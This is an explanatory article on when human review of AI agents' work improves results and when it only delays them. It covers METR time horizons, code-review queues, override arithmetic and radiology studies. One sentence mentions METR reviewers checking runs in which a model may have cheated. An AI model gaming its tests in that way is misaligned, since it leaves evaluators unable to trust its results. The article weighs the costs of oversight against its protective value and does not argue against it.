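# Human oversight as a bottleneck in AI-assisted work: when human participation helps and when it only slows capable systems

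## What do people do in AI-assisted work, and when do they become the bottleneck?

Human oversight of AI-assisted work means directing, checking and approving what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. The subject has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that use tools such as search and code execution to pursue a goal over many steps. An agent can do hours of skilled work between instructions, so the pace of a project often depends on how fast people can read and approve its output. Some of this human work improves the result, some only delays it, and some makes it worse.

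In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a hospital research group wants to know whether follow-up phone calls reduce readmissions within thirty days of discharge. An agent cleans five years of records, fits a statistical model and drafts a page of results in twenty minutes. Under the group's rules, the senior statistician must approve any analysis before anyone uses it. She has other work and approves this one two days later, with no changes. The agent's work accounts for under 1% of the total time. Doubling the agent's speed would save ten minutes, while giving the statistician a free hour that afternoon would save most of two days.

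A bottleneck is the step whose limited capacity sets the output of the whole process. If agents in this group produce ten analyses a day and the statistician can read three, the group gets three a day, and adding agents only lengthens the queue. People are not always the bottleneck. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the thousand or so runs in a full test of a new model should take about a day, but the process typically takes at least one to two weeks. Some of that time goes to human reviewers, who check runs in which the model may have cheated, and some goes to restarts when the infrastructure breaks, which extra reviewers would not prevent.

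### The jobs inside "review"

The statistician in the hospital case changed nothing, but whether the two days were wasted depends on what she was there to do. A person in her position may have any of six jobs.

Someone has to set the goal by deciding which patients and which returns to count, and whether a planned second operation is a readmission. One instruction at the start rarely settles all of this. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 before its release. The model solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions, and on an open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

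A person may also supply knowledge that the agent lacks. The statistician might remember that the hospital changed how it recorded transfers in 2023, so part of that year's apparent drop in readmissions comes from the change in recording. The agent could not learn this from the records. METR points out that most real work depends on this kind of context, such as earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with an existing codebase.

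People also choose between defensible options, such as two ways of handling patients who moved away during the study. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Molecular LLM Agents*, describe the same job in chemistry. Conventional AI tools predict, generate or rank molecules, while the chemist still decides which evidence to trust, how to repair failures, and when to stop or go on to synthesis. Li, Liu and colleagues think the practical bottleneck is moving from individual subtasks to joining them together, which agents have begun to take over.

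By "review", most people mean catching errors, such as noticing that a faulty merge of two tables has counted some patients twice. Authorising is a separate job, in which someone gives permission for an action with consequences, such as sending the results to the hospital's managers or deleting the raw files. Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* gives the example of Operator, an OpenAI agent for online errands, which handed control back to the user for login credentials and payment details. Finally, someone answers for the result by explaining it, correcting it and taking the blame if it was wrong. Dan Leiva, a consultant quoted in TechTarget's *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, warns that "no one's going to push the red button" unless companies name that person and let them halt the process without penalty.

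The same person can add little in one of these jobs and be essential in another. The statistician, skimming two thousand lines of code between meetings, will probably miss the double counting, which a short automatic test would find. But she is the only one who remembers what happened in 2023. The hospital's data protection officer may not read code or make the analysis more correct, but if the hospital has made that officer responsible for releasing patient data, the officer must still sign off, however accurate the agent is. So evidence that people catch few errors doesn't justify no longer asking them what they want, nor does their good sense about goals justify making them read code.

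Axios observes that keeping humans in the loop assumes they make better decisions than AI, which is not always true. This assumption matters a lot when the human's job is to catch errors or choose between options, but not much when it is to give permission or take responsibility.

### In the loop, on the loop, and audit

A job can be done from different positions, and the position decides how long everyone else waits.

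With a human in the loop, a step takes effect only after a person approves or completes it. Under the hospital group's current rule, for example, the statistician must approve the results before they go any further. Her approval is a review gate, a fixed point where work stops until a person has looked at it.

With a human on the loop, the system proceeds while a person watches and can stop or redirect it. The agent would send its results to the group after twenty minutes and start the next analysis, while the statistician followed a running log and stepped in when something looked odd. Nobody would wait for her, but she would have to be watching when a problem appeared.

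An audit checks finished work or past actions, either all of them or a sample. The group would use every analysis immediately, and at the end of the month the statistician would pick ten out of a hundred and rework them. If one contained the double counting, she could correct the record and fix the agent's instructions, but she could not take back an email that had reached the managers three weeks earlier.

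Companies mix these positions. TechTarget reports that at the IT services firm Cognizant, a person in the loop must sign off on any transaction an agent initiates, where legal review, regulation or ethics calls for it. As trust in the agents grows, the firm is moving more processes to on-the-loop supervision, in which agents make decisions themselves and call a person in when a transaction falls outside their scope. Often a second agent makes that call. Everyday usage is looser, and Axios uses "human in the loop" for prompting an assistant, taking over at key moments, and reviewing finished work. Such a review is an in-the-loop check if the work cannot be released without it, and an audit if the work is already in use.

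Li and colleagues apply the same idea to chemistry agents, ranking them by the outermost feedback loop an agent can close without mandatory human intervention. As the levels rise, people hand over small, frequent decisions first and the choice of what to study last. At the lowest level, a person or a fixed workflow closes each consequential step. At the next level, the agent runs its own cycles of proposal, computation and revision. Above that, it also handles feedback from physical experiments, and at the top it works on the scientific agenda itself.

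None of these positions guarantees that the person contributes to the work. The analyst Fern Halper, also in TechTarget, asks whether the human is reasoning about the work or only looking at outputs and clicking to approve them. A statistician who approves everything without reading it is in the loop but only adds delay. This behavior can come from automation bias as well as laziness. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output, or the absence of an alert, instead of checking for oneself.

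### Better than whom?

Suppose that the statistician alone would get 70 analyses in 100 right, the agent alone 85, and the two together 80. Researchers call this augmentation, because the person does better with AI than alone. Synergy requires the pair to do better than whichever of the two is better alone. This pair does not, since the agent alone would get five more analyses right. If the agent alone got only 75 right, the same joint score of 80 would count as synergy. A study that compares people who have AI with people who don't can therefore find a real gain without showing whether the people were needed.

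A team falls short of its best when people rely on the AI too much or too little. Over-reliance is accepting an AI's output when it is wrong, as when the statistician approves the table with the double counting. Under-reliance is rejecting the output when it is right, as when she distrusts a sound model and replaces it with her own weaker one. Replacing the AI's output is called an override, and it can improve the result or make it worse. More review reduces over-reliance only if the reviewer can tell good output from bad. Otherwise, the reviewer will override correct work along with the faulty.

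### How much an agent can do before anyone looks

These distinctions matter more now that agents no longer need a new instruction every few minutes. The main evidence for this is METR's measurements of time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the AI completes with a given probability, usually 50%.

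METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Agents then attempt the same tasks, several times each, and an automatic scorer marks every attempt as a success or a failure. For each AI, METR fits a curve that links the probability of success *p* to the human time *t*:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

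Here α reflects how capable the AI is, and β reflects how steeply its success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. In March 2025 it was about an hour for the best model. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it was up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

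A 27-hour horizon refers to how long a task would take a person, not how long the agent runs. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a job that would take a specialist more than three working days may come back within one. A person who stops to check an agent at the edge of its ability used to face about an hour's worth of human work and now faces half a week's. Organisations are not obviously ready for that. In a Deloitte survey cited by TechTarget, 74% of companies plan to deploy agents within two years, but only 21% say they have a mature model for governing them.

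At its 50% time horizon, an agent fails as often as it succeeds, but the failures are not spread evenly across tasks. METR gave tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours to an agent based on GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A reviewer who doesn't know which kind of task she has assigned therefore learns little from the average success rate.

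Horizons shrink quickly as the required reliability rises. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the Anthropic model behind the March 2025 figure, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites about 55 minutes at 50% success and about 20 minutes at 80%. *BRIDGE* (2026), which estimates task lengths from models' performance, has a similar ratio, roughly two hours to 40 minutes. METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The fitted curve allows a rough guess. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's two figures imply a slope (β) of about 0.95 and a 99% horizon of about two minutes. A model with a 27-hour horizon at 50% and an equally steep curve would reach about ten hours at 80% and just under one hour at 99%. These figures are extrapolated rather than measured, but they suggest how a system can be capable of days of work and still be unsafe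 to leave unchecked for an afternoon.

Unlike METR's tasks, the agent's work at the hospital also has no automatic scorer to detect failures. A wrong table looks much like a right one, so the statistician has to judge whether the results are correct.

The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than their absolute values. In a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks hardly get harder for AIs between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing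 it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Recent growth has been above the 30-minute mark, which makes it harder to dismiss.

The weakest step is applying the figures to ordinary work. METR's tasks are well specified, and the people it timed had no prior context, like new hires. Models do worse on messier work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) describes how Hong, of the research organisation Epoch AI, tried six models on the organisation's own tasks. None of them, including the two strongest, met the standard Epoch AI sets for employees. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the time horizons that OpenAI and Google report for work inside the companies with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80% success, the extrapolations were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. METR's own update suggests that models also fall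 short on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by AI useful.

This leads to two claims about human participation. The first is that it protects quality. In TechTarget, Mike Kazmier, head of AI at the software holding company Banyan, compares AI agents to brilliant five-year-olds who sometimes run in front of a car, and he sees no chance that businesses will let them work entirely alone. The second is that human participation mainly delays systems that would have got the answer right anyway, or adds new mistakes. Both can be true in the same project. For example, the statistician may save the study because she remembers 2023, even if her reading of the code adds nothing. Which claim fits a given step depends on how often the person changes the output,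 whether the changes improve it, and how much other work has to wait.

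## How much output is lost while work waits for people?

The best measurements of this loss come from software, because programming teams log nearly every step of their work. A developer saves a set of related edits as a commit, then bundles commits into a pull request, which is a request for colleagues to accept the change. A reviewer reads the pull request, may ask for revisions, and merges it into the main version of the project. Every so often, someone packages the project as a release for others to install. If people hold up AI-assisted work, AI should raise output a lot where the code is written and less at each later step.

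### From written code to released software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this pattern among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant code-hosting site. They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task alone and submit a finished pull request.

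The study paired each developer who adopted a tool with one who never did but who was similarly active on the same date a year earlier. Many developers now use AI without leaving a public trace, so a comparison group from the same year would have included some of them. For each pair, the study tracked how far weekly output diverged relative to its level before adoption. It measured the lasting effect over weeks 21 to 30 because adopters tend to produce a burst of experiments at first.

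Adding the three generations together, commits rose by 180%, the number of projects a developer worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. The separate gains were:

| Output per developer | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
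| Projects | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | none reported |

The totals add up gains from different groups of people. The autocomplete users adopted it in 2022 and the agent users in 2025, so no single group gained the full 180%. Demirer and colleagues also credit no releases to autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases themselves. If those agents are left out of the commit count too, commits still rise by about 140%, compared with 30% for releases.

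Developers choose when to adopt a tool, and they may do so just as a busy project starts, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. To check for this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same comparison on two products without AI. They found that a paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits. After developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, commits settled 23% higher. Even if busy periods caused all of that increase, they would explain only a small part of the 109% increase for interactive agents.

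The evidence on releases is weaker. It includes only developers who had published a release in the eleven weeks before adoption, about one in six of those who took up Anthropic's Claude Code. The gain in releases was 29% for Claude Code but indistinguishable from zero for the other two tools with separate figures. Counting releases also doesn't measure how much each one contains. A team that publishes monthly could put twice as many features into each release without changing the count. The data cover only public projects, and the only evidence on quality is indirect, from app store ratings and downloads.

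### What an elasticity of 0.25 implies

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much of a gain passes from one stage to the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like car bodies and wheels. Above one, having plenty of one input can largely make up for a lack of the other. They estimate the elasticity at 0.25, which is close to fixed proportions.

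A simple formula with this elasticity shows how rigid that is. Let *X* be the AI-made input, *H* the human effort and *Y* the output:

*Y* = (0.5·*X*⁻³ + 0.5·*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 is (0.25 − 1)/0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. The equal weights of 0.5 are illustrative. When *X* and *H* are both 1, *Y* is 1. Tripling *X* shrinks the first term from 0.5 to about 0.019 and leaves the second at 0.5, so *Y* rises to 1.24, a gain of about 24%. With unlimited AI output *X*, the first term disappears and *Y* reaches only 1.26, a gain of about 26%.

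Once *X* has tripled, tripling it again therefore adds only about 1% to output, while 10% more human effort adds nearly 10%.

The gain also depends on the weights. Demirer and colleagues put 0.75 on the input from the previous stage, which raises the gain from tripling it to 53% and the maximum gain to 59%. But in their model code passes through five such stages before release, and the gain shrinks at each one. Starting from autocomplete's 228% gain in lines of code, the formula gives gains of 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36% measured), 19% for pull requests (11% measured), 13% for projects (14% measured) and 9% for releases (10% measured).

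The model fits well, but it has two adjustable numbers and only five results to match. It also assumes that human effort is the scarce input. A shortage of anything else that code needs, such as testing machines or ideas worth building, would produce the same curve if its supply had not grown with the amount of code. Finally, the model holds human effort fixed at every later stage, although developers can move from writing code to reading it.

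The elasticity also comes from autocomplete alone. Applied to interactive agents, the same numbers underpredict the gains in files, commits and pull requests by roughly two-thirds. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to agents helping directly with those later stages, and they expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as tools take on more stages. So 0.25 reasonably describes the effect of AI that speeds up only one step, but it is a poor forecast for AI that speeds up several.

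### Reviewers under load

People blame code review for delays more often than any other human stage, and *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) has the data to observe it directly. The August 2026 version uses records from 718 firms and about 700,000 workers, collected by a company that sells analytics on engineering teams. They cover roughly 300 million events from code repositories, task trackers and calendars between January 2021 and March 2026.

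Chen and Stratton compared how each firm changed after adopting AI tools with how firms that adopted later or not at all changed over the same months. This staggered difference-in-differences design assumes that the two groups would have followed similar paths without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depends largely on how long a firm's security checks, legal approval and pilots take, which has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. The assumption would fail if firms hurried the purchase because their engineers were already overloaded.

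Chen and Stratton found that after firms adopted AI agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, but finished work did not rise significantly. They measured finished work by the tasks a team closes once the code is running in its product, and could rule out a gain above 12%. Reviews took longer, reviewers wrote more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Earlier AI assistants, which mostly suggested code, had much smaller effects on coding.

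A November update covers 655 firms and runs to August 2026. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports that it estimates a 35.7% rise in pull requests and a 13.7% rise in closed tasks, the second of which Chen and Stratton call borderline. The time from submission to approval rose by 56.1%. The August version had ruled out a 12% rise in closed tasks, and the new estimate is higher than that, so the size of the output gain is far from settled. The estimate may be higher simply because the later data include better agents.

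Approval time thus rose by more than the number of pull requests. Queues often behave like this. When items arrive at random and one reviewer takes them in turn, with handling times that also vary at random, the average time an item spends waiting and under review is:

average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

If a reviewer can handle ten items a day and receives eight, each item takes half a day on average to clear review, with a tenth of a day spent on reading and the rest on waiting. Raising arrivals to 9.5 a day, an increase of less than a fifth, quadruples the average to two days. At ten or more arrivals a day, the queue grows without limit. At twelve, the backlog reaches about twenty items after ten working days.

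Returned work makes this worse because it joins the queue again. If the reviewer receives eight new items a day and sends back 15% of what she reads, she has about 9.4 reviews to do each day, and each takes an average of 1.7 days, including the wait, instead of half a day. A small increase in capacity can shorten the delay just as sharply. At 9.5 arrivals a day, raising capacity from ten reviews a day to eleven cuts the average time from two days to two-thirds of a day.

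Real teams have several reviewers, who can take urgent changes first, so this formula can't by itself give the firms' delays. It also leaves out the increase in review time in the November data. Woodruff reports that changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer and that the review itself, once begun, took 58.5% longer. If the longer reviews reflect extra effort and not just interruptions, a reviewer who used to manage ten changes a day could now manage about six, while more were arriving.

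Waiting doesn't always reduce output, though. The hospital statistician, who receives eight analyses a day and can review ten, still approves eight a day, only later. Output is lost when more work arrives than reviewers can handle, when work goes stale before anyone reads it, or when reviewers would otherwise have been producing something. The last seems to have happened at the firms in the study. According to Woodruff, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on coding fell by 22.7% and labour spent on review rose by 43.4%. The firms prevented an endless backlog by moving time from coding to review.

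Hiring would not easily have solved the problem either. People who already knew the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it.

### Why a checkpoint costs more than its own duration

Putting a person in the middle of the agent's work, rather than at the end, causes another kind of loss, which *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) describes with a model of AI task chains. In a chain, the AI carries out consecutive steps, passing its output straight from one to the next, and a person checks only the last.

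Their example is a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI can do the middle three steps as one chain, with a single check on the draft. Checking the draft takes the same effort whether the AI did all three steps or only the last two, although the AI is less likely to succeed at all three. If the data scientist does the analysis herself, the chain breaks, and she has to check the data before using them and then check the report that the AI writes from her analysis.

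Suppose, for illustration, that the AI gets each of the three steps right 90% of the time, a check takes ten minutes, and the AI repeats the whole chain after a failed check. All three steps succeed together 73% of the time, so the data scientist needs 1.37 checks on average, or about 14 minutes. If she does the middle step herself in five minutes, she has to check the first and third steps separately, which takes about 11 minutes each on average. Her total is then 27 minutes, over 13 minutes more than if the AI had done all three steps.

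On these numbers, the unbroken chain would take less of her time even if the AI got the middle step wrong half the time. A firm may therefore be right to give AI a step that a person does better, because giving it to the person would add another checkpoint.

More output is lost when projects have to queue for a reviewer. Suppose a reviewer can do ten checks a day and 4.75 projects arrive daily. With one check per project, each project spends about a fifth of a day with her. Adding a second check to every project raises her load to 9.5 checks a day. Each check then takes two days on average, including time in the queue, so each project spends four days with her even though she works at the same speed.

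To see whether workplaces follow this logic, Demirer and colleagues combined a US database of occupational tasks with data on which tasks people use AI for. The steps that AI carried out were usually next to each other. AI did fewer steps in jobs where the steps suited to it were scattered than in jobs where the same number were grouped together. In tutoring, for example, they are scattered because preparation alternates with asking the student questions, whereas a lecturer can hand over most of the preparation in one block. When similar steps appeared in different occupations, AI did them more often where it also did the neighbouring steps.

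These patterns fit the theoretical model, but they don't measure how much output is lost at a checkpoint. A language model supplied the order of steps in each occupation, rather than observation of people at work. The theoretical model also assumes that the final check is reliable. That is its most doubtful assumption for research, where errors like the hospital's double counting are hard to see in the finished page. Moving the check to the end saves time only if the error is still visible there, so any rule for choosing review points has to consider both the time saved and whether reviewers can still see the errors.

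### Would faster approval have produced more?

The November figures give a rough upper estimate of the output lost in software. If the extra pull requests had closed tasks at the same rate as the earlier ones, closed tasks would have risen by 35.7% instead of 13.7%. Output was therefore about 16% below that level. Slow review explains the whole shortfall only if the code was good, nothing else delayed it and somebody wanted it.

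Woodruff doubts the first assumption. Developers submitted more pull requests after adoption, and Chen and Stratton's model implies these were of lower quality, yet reported bugs per developer did not change significantly. Woodruff concludes that reviewers were catching the extra defects and sending them back, so the delay was protecting the product. The rise in comments and revisions supports this reading, since reviewers who approve code unread don't comment or request revisions. But bug reports would also have stayed the same if the AI's code was about as sound as earlier code and reviewers were asking for changes of style. Bug reports are also a poor proxy for serious failures, and Woodruff notes that the study has no data on incidents.

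*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a firm that told its developers to double their output with AI. After ten months, merged pull requests per developer had nearly doubled, and each reviewer handled about twice as many. Automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Even so, the rates at which developers reversed or fixed merged changes stayed flat.

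Bug reports held steady where people reviewed more carefully, but reversals and fixes also held steady where people reviewed less. Perhaps the second firm's automated reviewers made up the difference, much of the human reading had never caught anything, or the defects are there and nobody has found them yet. One firm's record isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it does make steady bug counts weaker evidence that reviewers are useful. It is also not clear that adding AI reviewers relieves the people. In *Level Up!*, a 2026 survey with 2,590 respondents, those who used AI for review reported no less difficulty with volume.

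Woodruff reports that in Chen and Stratton's simulation of the next five years, output rises by 57.8% by 2031 and then levels off if review continues at its current pace. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341.4%. Woodruff worries that managers will pursue the larger gain by loosening approval, which shortens measured review times just as better tests would. The simulated gain is worthwhile only if faster reviews still catch the same problems.

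Some work waits for computer systems rather than people. In an engineering post, Anthropic (2026) reports that it merged around 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day as of September. The company says its main bottleneck is infrastructure built for human scale, meaning the systems that store code, build programs from it and automatically test each change. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) reports that a team of seven built a new system for storing code and completed the move to it in five months.

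According to Willison's description of Anthropic's chart, merges per weekday rose from around 1,000 at the start of the year to about 17,000 in early September, with a peak of 30,401 on September 9. The September figure may therefore describe the busiest days better than a typical one. The company also replaced pull requests with a new kind of change request over the summer, and if developers now submit smaller changes, the count overstates the growth in work.

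Even so, people can't read every change at this volume. At ten minutes each, 30,000 changes would take 5,000 hours, or an eight-hour day for 625 people. Human checking had already become a constraint for some of the company's engineers before the steepest growth. O'Reilly, the technology publisher, reports that Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June that verification, code review and security had replaced coding as bottlenecks. The two accounts are compatible, because different teams can wait for different things and relieving one constraint exposes the next.

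Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied Chen and Stratton's data, suggested further explanations when an early version of the study appeared. Engineers may spend the time they save on testing or tidying old code, which closes no additional tasks. Firms may also be limiting AI to low-risk maintenance, or it may be too early to see the gains. Another possibility is that teams now take on larger tasks, so the same number of closed tasks represents more work. Chen and Stratton tested this by predicting how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average.

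Finally, users may not want more software. Apple's App Store gained 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month before early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. If slow approval had been keeping useful apps from the public, total use should have risen as more of them got through. Demirer and colleagues measured use by counting the ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found that the total stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%.

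The extra apps may be poor because their developers still lack the time to test and polish them, which would be another human bottleneck. Or the apps may be good but competing for a fixed amount of attention, so approving them sooner would add almost nothing. Demirer and colleagues cannot distinguish between these explanations. Their data also leave out the software that companies write for their own use. Weak demand is a less likely explanation there, because someone has often asked for a feature before anyone starts to code it.

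## Does a person working with an AI do better than the AI alone?

Waiting for a reviewer is worthwhile only if the reviewed work is better than what the AI would have produced alone. Only experiments that also test the AI on its own can show this.

### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments that reported scores for the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The search covered January 2020 to June 2023. Many of the experiments tested several set-ups or measured more than one outcome, so there were 370 comparisons in total.

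Some experiments counted correct answers and others rated quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *c* × (average score of the pair − average score of the better party alone) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores, and *c* is a correction for small samples, slightly below 1. If test scores typically vary by 10 points around the average, a *g* of −0.23 means the person and the AI together scored about 2.3 points lower than the better of the two did alone.

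Across all the experiments, the average difference between the pairs and the better of the person or the AI working alone was −0.23 (95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Compared with people working alone, the pairs scored 0.64 higher. The experiments therefore showed augmentation, since AI helped people, but not synergy, since the better of the two would usually have done better alone.

This comparison is demanding because it picks the better party after the results are in, and an organisation may not know beforehand which one that is. When the two are almost equal, the higher score is also partly luck, which makes the pair look slightly worse than it is. But luck can't explain the largest difference in the data. The pair did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (average *g* = −0.54), but beat both when the person was better alone (average *g* = +0.46).

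One experimental design in the collection shows both outcomes. The participants came from the same pool, used the same interface and had an AI of the same accuracy, but the tasks differed:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people working with the AI were 14 points more accurate than people alone but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. In more than 95% of the set-ups that Vaccaro and colleagues collected, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion. They suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it override the AI when it is right.

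The type of task mattered too. The average was −0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks came from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, with the person supplying the idea and the AI filling in routine parts. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and one had to defer to the other. The hospital statistician who approves or rejects a finished analysis is in a similar position.

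### Newer systems

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative, so it was quite unlike today's language models. The losses also seemed to be fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023.

The same team has since repeated the exercise for generative AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, describe a system in which AI agents search for experiments, read them, extract the figures and update the averages as new papers appear. By October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 higher than people without it. Only 54 experiments also tested the AI alone, and in those the person and AI together scored 0.35 lower than whichever of the two did better alone. Excluding eight experiments with unusual results reduces the gap to 0.20, which is still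 statistically significant.

So generative AI has not removed the loss, though the new estimate also has weaknesses. The experiments that tested the AI alone may differ from the rest. AI agents did nearly all the reading, and people checked only 30 papers at each stage. A second AI, from a different company, checked the figures taken from another 30 papers and found no errors in the averages, spreads or sample sizes. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so it lags behind the technology.

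### The arithmetic of overrides

Whether a reviewer raises or lowers an AI's accuracy depends on how many errors there are to correct and what she does to the answers that were already right. Suppose the AI gets a share *e* of cases wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *d* of the wrong answers and spoils a share *f* of the right ones. Then:

accuracy without review = 1 − *e*

accuracy with review = (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*) + *e*·*d*

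change in accuracy = *e*·*d* − (1 − *e*)·*f*

The change is positive only when *e* is greater than *f* / (*d* + *f*).

A reviewer who corrects half of an AI's errors and spoils 5% of its right answers improves the result only if the AI is wrong more than about 9% of the time. If the AI errs in 20% of cases, 1,000 answers include 200 errors, of which she corrects 100. She also spoils 40 of the 800 right answers, so accuracy rises by 6 percentage points. If the AI errs in 5% of cases, she corrects 25 of the 50 errors but spoils an average of 47.5 of the 950 right answers, so accuracy falls by 2.25 percentage points.

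The reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but the better AI gives her fewer errors to correct and more right answers that she might wrongly change. If the AI erred in only 1% of cases, she would improve the results only if she wrongly changed fewer than about one in 200 of its right answers.

The formula also gives minimums for the experiments above. Accuracy on the birds rose from 73% for the AI alone to 90% with people involved, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they also changed any right answers to wrong ones. On the hotel reviews, accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, so people must have changed at least 5.5% of the AI's right answers to wrong ones.

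The calculation weights all errors equally and leaves out the reviewer's time, but how serious an error is and how long review takes both matter when deciding what to review. It also treats *d* and *f* as fixed. In practice, a better AI may leave only the errors that are hardest to see, and people tend to look less carefully when they rarely find anything. Both effects would lower *d* as *e* falls, making review less useful than the formula predicts.

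The AI's error rate, *e*, also varies between cases. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases overall, but in 32% of the tenth it marks as uncertain and 2% of the rest. The same reviewer would lower accuracy by 2.25 percentage points by checking every case, but raise it by about 1.3 points by checking only the uncertain tenth.

Organisations rarely know *d* and *f*, and the number of overrides doesn't reveal them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first they rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected 12%. They may have dismissed fewer real clots (a fall in *f*) or caught fewer false alarms (a fall in *d*).

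Patient mortality did not change while the number of scans per radiologist nearly doubled. That is reassuring about the arrangement as a whole, but mortality is too coarse a measure to show whether the remaining overrides were right. Some radiologists rejected half of the clots the AI reported and others almost none, and these rates can't all have been the best ones unless the radiologists' patients were very different. To estimate *d* and *f*, the hospital would need to establish the right answer for a sample of scans independently of both the AI and the radiologist.

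### Radiologists with an X-ray classifier

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, studied in more detail what people do with an AI's answer. They had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of each condition. They hired most of the radiologists through teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for hospitals. The others worked at a hospital group in Vietnam.

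They saw only the X-ray for some patients. For others, they also saw the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. One group read every patient's X-ray under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones.

Follow-up tests don't exist for many chest conditions, so Agarwal and colleagues used the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. "Accuracy" here means agreement with that panel. The panel had seen the clinical histories, which put the AI at a disadvantage.

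Even so, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with a condition gets a higher score than one without it, so guessing would give 0.5. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's own estimate reached 0.88, so the radiologists' estimates contained information that the AI's predictions lacked.

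Seeing the AI's predictions did not improve their diagnoses. Their estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's but on average no closer to the panel's, and reading took about 4% longer. The clinical history did help, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the panel's.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. The radiologists improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, and got worse when it gave an intermediate probability. They also improved when they had been unsure, and got worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

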